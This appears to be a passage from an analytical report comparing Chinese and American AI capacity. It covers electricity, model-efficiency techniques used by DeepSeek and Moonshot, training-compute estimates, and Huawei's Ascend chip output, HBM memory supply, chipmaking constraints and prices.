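| Generating capacity added in 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW | 8.4 | Lehane |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh | 2.4 | Yew and Wen |
| Electricity used by data centres (China 2025, US 2024) | 170 billion kWh | 192 billion kWh | 0.9 | Li |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | about 10% | 72% | 0.14 | Epoch AI |

OpenAI compared new capacity, the measure on which the United States looks worst. This measure overstates the difference in usable power, because much of what China builds is solar, which produces nothing at night. The third row counts all data centres, including those that do no AI work, but American data centres used more electricity than Chinese ones, even though the American figure is from a year earlier and the United States generates less than half as much electricity as China.

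China also gets less computing from each unit of electricity. If the Huawei and Google sites in Epoch AI's 2028 forecasts are typical of their countries, China will need 5.7 times as much electricity for AI as the United States to match its computing power.

Those who expect China to win can answer that these figures come from a period when China was short of chips, and that its spare power will be an advantage once it has more of them. The projections that Li cites are consistent with this, since Chinese computing centres would use around 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030 and American data centres 649 billion. But the total, about 1,450 billion, is about 50% more than the 950 billion that the IEA, as quoted by Pochelyntsev, projected for all the world's data centres. Either some of these projections are much too high or they cover different things. The Chinese projection also assumes that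 there will be enough chips to use the electricity, which is the point in dispute.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that a country unable to deliver gigawatts to its clusters will lose its lead however many chips it has. But she considers computing power China's tightest constraint, and wants Washington both to speed up energy permits and to keep updating its export controls.

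## The view that better engineering can make up for missing hardware

Counts of chips and gigawatts don't measure how efficiently a developer uses them. A third group argues that scarcity has made Chinese developers so efficient that the hardware gap matters less than it seems. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI: "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Zhang said this had forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency.

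The view spread in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 with much less compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that some people concluded American chip controls rested on a false assumption. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Bank of America analysts made the more modest claim that large training runs and better model designs could bring big advances in China despite limited compute (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

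### Using a small part of the model for each word

The largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and the model uses only the few with the highest scores, so it can have many parameters while doing little arithmetic per token.

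DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, which comes to about 222 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the full figure at about 250 billion, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token.

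Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn the most and receive still more tokens, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the router's scores after each training step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

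Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert has to stay in memory in case the router picks it. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 70 H100s. The design eases China's shortage of computing speed but worsens its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), unless developers save memory in other ways.

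### Compressing the memory of earlier text

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Its attention layers relate each new token to the earlier ones, and they store numbers for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, and the chip has to read through it for each new token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' demand for memory grows more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of fast memory such as HBM grows by less than 50% a year.

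An attention layer makes many comparisons in parallel, and the original design stores separate numbers for each one. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed entry per token for all of them and rebuilds the separate numbers when it needs them. V3's cache of these entries takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model, which already shares some entries between comparisons. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, V3's cache takes 9 gigabytes, compared with 66 for Llama's.

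### Shorter numbers and busier chips

DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, when 16-bit was usual. The 8-bit numbers are less precise, but they are faster to process and take half the memory. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 store their experts' parameters in 4 bits, which would shrink K3 from 5.6 terabytes to about 1.4. Both companies introduced 4-bit numbers only after the main stage of training, so the saving comes mostly in reinforcement learning and in serving users. The saving is also mainly in memory. On current chips, V4's mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers runs no faster than 8-bit alone.

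Mixture of experts also creates a lot of network traffic, since each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results sent back. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, so waiting for data was a particular problem. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips processed one batch of tokens while the network carried another.

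*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a finer version, which divides the experts into small groups and starts calculating as soon as the first group's data arrives. Compared with software that did not combine the steps this way, it served users 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast and ran some reinforcement learning work nearly twice as fast. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

DeepSeek also worked out how fast the links need to be. For V4's larger version, calculation can hide all the communication if

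chip speed (FLOP per second) ÷ link speed (bytes per second) ≤ 6,144

By this formula, Huawei's faster Ascend 950, which performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second, and faster links would add little. Slower chips don't need links as fast, which helps Chinese developers.

Overlapping keeps the chips busy, but it does not make a single answer arrive quickly. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for one user over an ordinary data-centre network, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's rack of 72 tightly linked chips. These are theoretical limits, but they suggest that better hardware can still bring gains that software cannot.

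### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and published its chip-hours, with a cost based on an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Divided among 2,048 chips, the main stage took 54 days. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the size of the run was:

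(6 × 37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With the fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, the total is 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about an eightieth of the 100,000-H100 run in the worked example.

These figures also show that DeepSeek's efficiency came from designing a model that needed less arithmetic, not from getting an extraordinary amount out of its chips. The main stage used 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 340 to 390 trillion operations per second. That is 35 to 39% of the 16-bit peak, an ordinary level of utilisation, and half that share of the 8-bit peak. At the same speed, a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama would have needed about 530 days on DeepSeek's cluster to train on as many tokens.

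Apertus, a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took more than twice as many chip-hours to train as V3, which has nearly ten times as many parameters. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Apertus as trained on about 15 trillion tokens over roughly 6 million H200 hours.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's figures for V3 against general formulas for training costs. The formulas predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figures. V3 was cheap for reasons that researchers already understood, so its low cost is believable but does not show that V3 departed from the usual relationship between model size, data and compute.

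The $5.6 million widely cited as the price of building a frontier model covers only the rent of chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and the table has no entry for training the R1-type models whose reasoning DeepSeek transferred to V3. If the final run took roughly 10 to 23% of research compute, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's research compute for V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million.

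Even so, DeepSeek used little compute compared with its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 at ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 changed

Since V3, Chinese developers have built much larger models while using an even smaller share of each one per token:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Used per token | Share used |
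|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

DeepSeek designed V4 for long tasks, which may require a context of a million tokens. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry and reads only the 1,024 entries that look most relevant. The other merges every 128 tokens into an entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

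With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the work. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a successor to the smaller version of V4. The new model compresses the attention memory further.

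Training efficiency improved less. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so training it took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests before the final stages of training, it beat V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most benchmarks, though not on some tests of coding and mathematics. DeepSeek therefore got a somewhat better model with somewhat less compute, and the model costs much less to run. DeepSeek still used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as it had for V3, nearly 10^25 FLOP.

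Moonshot changed attention more radically by replacing the growing cache in 69 of K3's 93 layers with Kimi Delta Attention. This method keeps a fixed-size table and updates it with every token, letting old information fade. Such a table cannot reliably recall an exact word from far back, so the other 24 layers use DeepSeek's latent attention. Based on figures in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a million-token text needs about 28 gigabytes of cache, compared with 107 if every layer used latent attention. For texts under about 2,900 tokens, the new design needs slightly more memory.

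K3 also has 896 experts per layer, up from 384 in K2, and uses 16 of them for each token. To reduce traffic between chips, Moonshot halved the data sent to these experts for each token. It also let later layers read the output of much earlier ones directly. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), estimates that these changes, with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in turning compute into capability. If so, Moonshot could have matched K2 with about 40% of the compute.

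Moonshot instead chose to build a larger model, K3. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts it at 104 billion parameters per token, more than three times the number that *Kimi K2* (2025) gives for the earlier model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that developers of open models have neglected the main stage of training and need to scale it up. Efficiency had not reduced the company's need for chips, and a shortage of compute forced it to pause new subscriptions when K3 came out.

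K3's size also makes its results weaker evidence of better engineering. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) infers from a remark by the head of Cursor, an American coding company, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. If that is right, K3 has almost twice as many parameters as Opus, which it beat on some tests. American companies rarely publish parameter counts, so the comparison is rough.

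### Whether richer rivals gain as much

Better engineering narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones. If both double their efficiency, a developer with ten times as much compute keeps the same tenfold advantage. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods and release their models, so American companies can use both. Rhodium Group predicted in early 2025 that DeepSeek's rivals would use its work without cutting their budgets and would build bigger models.

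The exchange also runs in the other direction. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google used mixture of experts in 2020 in GShard, a model with more than 600 billion parameters. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that has 120 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them per token.

Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute are more likely to fall behind in finding new methods than to get ahead. Testing new ideas takes compute, and the richest companies can pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models.

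Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and another with 10^26. If both adopt a new method that doubles the efficiency of the smaller run but quadruples that of the larger, the second developer's advantage in effective compute grows from 10 times to 20.

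Even if rivals failed to copy a better method, it would make up for only a limited amount of time. The compute used for frontier runs grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth, and a 2.5-fold gain equals about 7. If K3 improved on K2 by 2.5 times, as Moonshot estimates, and American developers had made no progress of their own that year, the improvement would have closed about 7 of those 17 months, or two-fifths of the gap.

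### Whether scarcity leads to bolder research

Defenders of the view reply that scarcity changes which ideas developers try. A company short of chips has a strong reason to try an unproven method that could save a lot of compute, while a richer one may prefer a familiar method because a failed run would cost more. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's main training stage cost $5.3 million, while running 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost $432 million.

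This argument is weaker than it appears from those sums, because the loss matters to a company as a share of its resources. A small developer could lose two months of work on its main cluster if a run on 2,048 chips failed, while a company with 100,000 chips could try the same idea on 2% of them.

Published work gives this view some support. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both replaced basic parts of their models. DeepSeek took a risk with V4, whose error rate jumped repeatedly during training, even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier point. DeepSeek found two remedies but says it does not fully understand why they work. V3's training had needed no such repairs. Moonshot was more cautious and tested Kimi Delta Attention on a 48-billion-parameter model in October 2025 before using it in K3.

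But leading American companies disclose little about the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies have taken fewer risks or only published less.

A better argument for the view is that some memory savings help more in China. HBM supply limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2026, so a method that cuts attention memory by 90% eases China's most important shortage. American developers also benefit, but less, because they can buy chips with plenty of HBM.

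AI models are also starting to do this engineering. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising the low-level code that runs on the chips. This helps a small team, but Epoch AI points out that the richest companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. If models take over the work of saving compute, success will depend more on how much compute a developer already has.

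## How many AI chips China can make

People who expect chips to hold China back and people who expect electricity to put it ahead disagree most about how fast Chinese factories can increase chip production. Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, with a combined rated speed of 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is at most 6%.

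Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the memory Huawei can get. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer in China than processor dies, and each version of Huawei's Ascend chip works only with certain kinds of memory.

### Four supplies of memory

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
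| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The numbers of chips and the total come from Epoch AI. The H100e in each row are based on the chips' rated speeds. Both versions of the 950 are rated at about half the speed of an H100, and the older 910C at just under 0.8 times the speed.

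Half of the chips in Epoch AI's total are Huawei's 950PRs. Huawei describes their memory as its own type of HBM but has not said who makes it, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to the low-power kind used in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT makes in large amounts. The 950PR's memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's HBM, and in a picture said to show the chip, it sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The figure of 750,000 950PRs is Huawei's reported target, so Epoch AI's total depends on Huawei meeting it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May 2026 that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year.

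The 910Cs depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China bought before American export controls took effect. The Commerce Department announced the controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month alone, and puts the whole stockpile at 13 million.

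Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of these memory stacks, or 10.4 million. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contain about 6.1 million stacks, but making them used 7.6 million because a fifth of packages fail. That leaves 2.8 million stacks. Each 910C needs eight, so at the same failure rate the remaining stacks are enough for 280,000 chips. Memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

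The smuggling estimates are the weakest part. Epoch AI treats above-normal revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggled sales and converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Reuters' sources say HBM on the Chinese grey market costs several times the normal price. If the distributors charged that much, the same revenue would represent far less memory.

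About 43% of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Many of the 910C's processor dies are also foreign. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. They expected this supply to run out by mid-2026.

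Other evidence on the total is mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is almost the same as the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues, but both are far above the 200,000 to 300,000 that McGuire cites. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is harder to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs in the table would alone bring in about that much, leaving nothing for the 950DTs. Large customers may pay less than those prices, but Huawei may also ship somewhat fewer than 1.5 million chips.

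### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also estimates how much Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM. In 2026 it could make only the 240,000 chips in the table's third row, which total 120,000 H100e, or about half a percent of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it could make about 1 million H100e a year, still only about 1% of the nearly 100 million that Nvidia would be making.

This second series is too strict a measure of self-sufficiency because it excludes the 950PR, whose memory is probably also Chinese. Including it would raise the 2026 figure to about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. But the extra chips would be slow at generating answers, and therefore at much of reinforcement learning.

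The gap between the two companies in this series is the product of two smaller gaps:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM to narrow because CXMT will devote more of its factories to HBM and waste less of what it makes. The gap in computing power per unit of memory widens as Nvidia brings out faster chips. With as much usable HBM as Nvidia, Huawei could produce more than a third as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but only a ninth as much in 2028. Memory would still limit how many chips Huawei could make, but the weakness of each chip would explain much more of the gap in total computing power.

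Part of the change comes from design decisions. The 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 each combine half an H100e of computing power with 96 gigabytes of HBM, while their successor, the Ascend 960, combines one H100e with 288 gigabytes. The 960 therefore has a third less computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia, by contrast, may use less memory than first reported. Early reports gave its Rubin Ultra chip a terabyte, but Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes because Nvidia is also short of HBM. Huawei could also use less memory per chip, but it would then need more processor dies for the same total amount of memory.

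Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed. On that measure, its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, again with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI calculates that even ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's. That much smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

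### How fast CXMT can make HBM

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the memory chips that manufacturers stack to make HBM. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier. XMC, a smaller Chinese competitor, also makes HBM, and Epoch AI assumes it produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make a million chips without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that forecast. Its total for all chips is higher than theirs, mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half its chips and because some of the stockpile lasted into 2026. Patel and colleagues had considered the slower memory unsuitable for leading language models.

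The two figures differ more than they appear to, because a 950DT needs four stacks, half as many as a 910C. If Huawei got three-quarters of CXMT's 2 million stacks and a fifth of packages failed, it could make 300,000 950DTs. Epoch AI therefore expects slightly less from Chinese memory makers in 2026 than was forecast earlier.

Analysts have become more optimistic about later years. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 490,000 wafers a month, for all kinds of memory, by 2030. Newer SemiAnalysis figures, which Epoch AI uses, imply about 500,000 by 2028. In these figures, the number used for HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so the factories' rate in December is a poor guide to the number of chips finished that year. Allowing for this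 delay and for the gradual increase during the year cuts Epoch AI's 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the kind that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said mass production was possible in 2027. But according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of December.

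The low yield is also a reason to expect fast growth, because CXMT would get almost three times as much memory from the same wafers if it reached SK Hynix's yield. But HBM3E made in November or December 2026 will not be in finished chips until 2027, so Epoch AI's 240,000 chips depend on older kinds of Chinese HBM. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that, as late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

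The estimate of 240,000 may therefore be too high, but leaving those chips out would lower Huawei's 2026 output only from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's. A delay would matter more in 2027, when the stockpile is gone.

### Chipmaking machines and their controls

Export controls also cover the machines for making memory and processors, but with large gaps. Patel and colleagues write that Washington routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own rules. Those governments often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines, as CXMT did in 2024 when it expected to be blacklisted. In September 2025, CXMT was still not on the American blacklist and could buy Japanese machines for making the vertical connections through a stack of HBM, one of the most important steps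 in making HBM.

Huawei has created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is building factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, the fourth most of any company in the world.

The controls do more to restrict how small SMIC, the main manufacturer of Huawei's processors, can make its transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistor density to remain about twice SMIC's through 2030.

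### Why processor dies are not yet the main shortage

SMIC wastes many dies, but Huawei has reduced the problem by making them smaller. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area of the die in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same formula, 18% of the 910C's dies (about 665 square millimetres each) and 35% of the 950's (about 400) would work. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer.

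A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies, of which about 50 would work at that rate. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million 950s of both versions, with two dies each. If a fifth of packages failed, SMIC would have to process about 4,500 wafers a month to make them. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to reach 100,000 through a fivefold increase over two years, which implies that SMIC would start from about 20,000. Even at 20,000 wafers a month, the 950s would take less than a quarter of that capacity.

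Nobody outside SMIC can check the yield assumed in this calculation, but the actual yield would have to be several times worse before dies became scarcer than HBM. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend made by SMIC takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC. At that pace, chips that Huawei orders in December 2026 would not be ready until August 2027.

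Dies could become scarce later. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but the SMIC process it will probably use fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Without a better design, each chip would need more than three times as much silicon. Making a million of them would then take roughly 14,000 wafers a month.

Huawei would have to fit this extra silicon into larger packages, and a fault in any added die or memory stack can ruin the whole package. But Chinese packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, have decades of experience working for foreign customers. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding, and the export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding two layers. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about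 27% in the first half of the year.

However, stacking lowers yields because both dies have to work. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of two phone processors would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei is starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

### Huawei's revised roadmap

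In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the first version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 instead of the fourth, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's table of the 2025 roadmap, and the new dates for the 970 and 980 come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

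| Chip | Date in the 2025 roadmap | Date since September 2026 | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 GB |
| 960 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 (DT), third quarter of 2027 (PR) | 2,000 | 288 GB |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 | 288 GB |
| 980 | None | 2029 | Not announced | Not announced |

The change narrows the speed gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips for most of 2027. Before the revision, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's on 4-bit numbers, which is Rubin's advantage over the 950. Rubin is just under nine times as fast as the 960.

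Huawei's total output will probably gain much less. As long as HBM limits production, making one 960 with 288 gigabytes means forgoing either two 144-gigabyte 950DTs, which together are just as fast, or three of the 96-gigabyte version, which together are faster. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

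### Joining weaker chips together

Huawei links more chips together to compensate for their slower speed. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, as Nvidia does with 72 chips in a rack. Each Huawei chip can send 400 gigabytes per second, less than half as much as Nvidia's Blackwell.

The larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so it arranges them in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the whole system. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links that many other chips share. Performance therefore depends on keeping most traffic between nearby chips.

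Mixture-of-experts models may suit such a system. With the experts spread over many chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them, and the messages between chips are small. But Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published how much data can pass between the two halves of a SuperPoD at once, so outsiders cannot tell how well one would handle a large training run.

Huawei's newest design, presented in September 2026, has 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A year earlier, Huawei had planned a version with 15,488, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The new system's rated speed is about 4,000 H100e, the same as that of 8,192 Ascend 950s. It also replaces 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units close to the processors, which leaves fewer parts to fail. Huawei says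 the system can train models with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to Levi Li's *Huawei Connect 2026* (2026).

Sales of linked systems have grown from more than 300 at over 20 customers in September 2025 to more than 1,000 at over 370 customers a year later. That is an average of fewer than three systems per customer, or about 1,000 chips if each system has 384, which is far too few for a frontier training run. Huawei also says its designs can join a million chips in one cluster, which would take two-thirds of the chips Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

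### Software and the failed DeepSeek run

Huawei's software, CANN, determines how much of this hardware a developer can use. Software can greatly affect speed even on identical chips. SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip in an Nvidia rack with one program for serving models, and 9,228 with another.

DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips before the Ascend 950 came out. The 950 has circuits that let it run code in the same style as Nvidia's chips. Huawei has also published much of the code for CANN, its software for Ascend chips, so that developers can fix it themselves.

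DeepSeek has since worked closely with Huawei. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model, and Huawei's systems could serve V4 on release day, according to Tom's Hardware. Serving a finished model is easier than training one because each copy runs on fewer chips and a fault interrupts some answers instead of the whole run. Huawei's ability to serve V4 therefore does not show that it has solved the problem that stopped R2.

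Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly, because Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have a strong incentive to find and fix its faults. The number of people doing so is unclear. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of more than four million CANN developers, but Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne. The larger number may include everyone who has ever registered.

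### Rising prices

By the autumn of 2026, the memory shortage had raised the prices of Huawei's AI chips. Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20 to 50% in two months. Since the start of the year, the price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

Reuters' sources attribute the higher prices to the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But the price of the 950PR rose by about a third, and Epoch AI says that chip has no HBM. If so, strong demand or more expensive ordinary memory must also have contributed.

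The new prices also weaken the case that Huawei's chips are good value. Epoch AI had assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 is about 3.4 times as fast per dollar, and the two chips have equal memory speed per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 is more than six times as fast per dollar and has almost twice the memory speed per dollar.

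### Cambricon and the other makers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of China's AI computing power. If that share holds in 2026, all Chinese companies together will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, less than 5% of Nvidia's output.

Cambricon is the largest of Huawei's Chinese competitors. The broker Guohai Securities, quoted by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Cambricon's new chip, the 690, had been in mass production since early 2026. The 690 has two processor dies and 196 gigabytes of HBM3, and it performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.7 H100e. Cambricon planned 500,000 chips for 2026. If all of them were 690s, they would total 350,000 H100e, more than the 220,000 H100e that Huawei's 80% share leaves for all its Chinese competitors.

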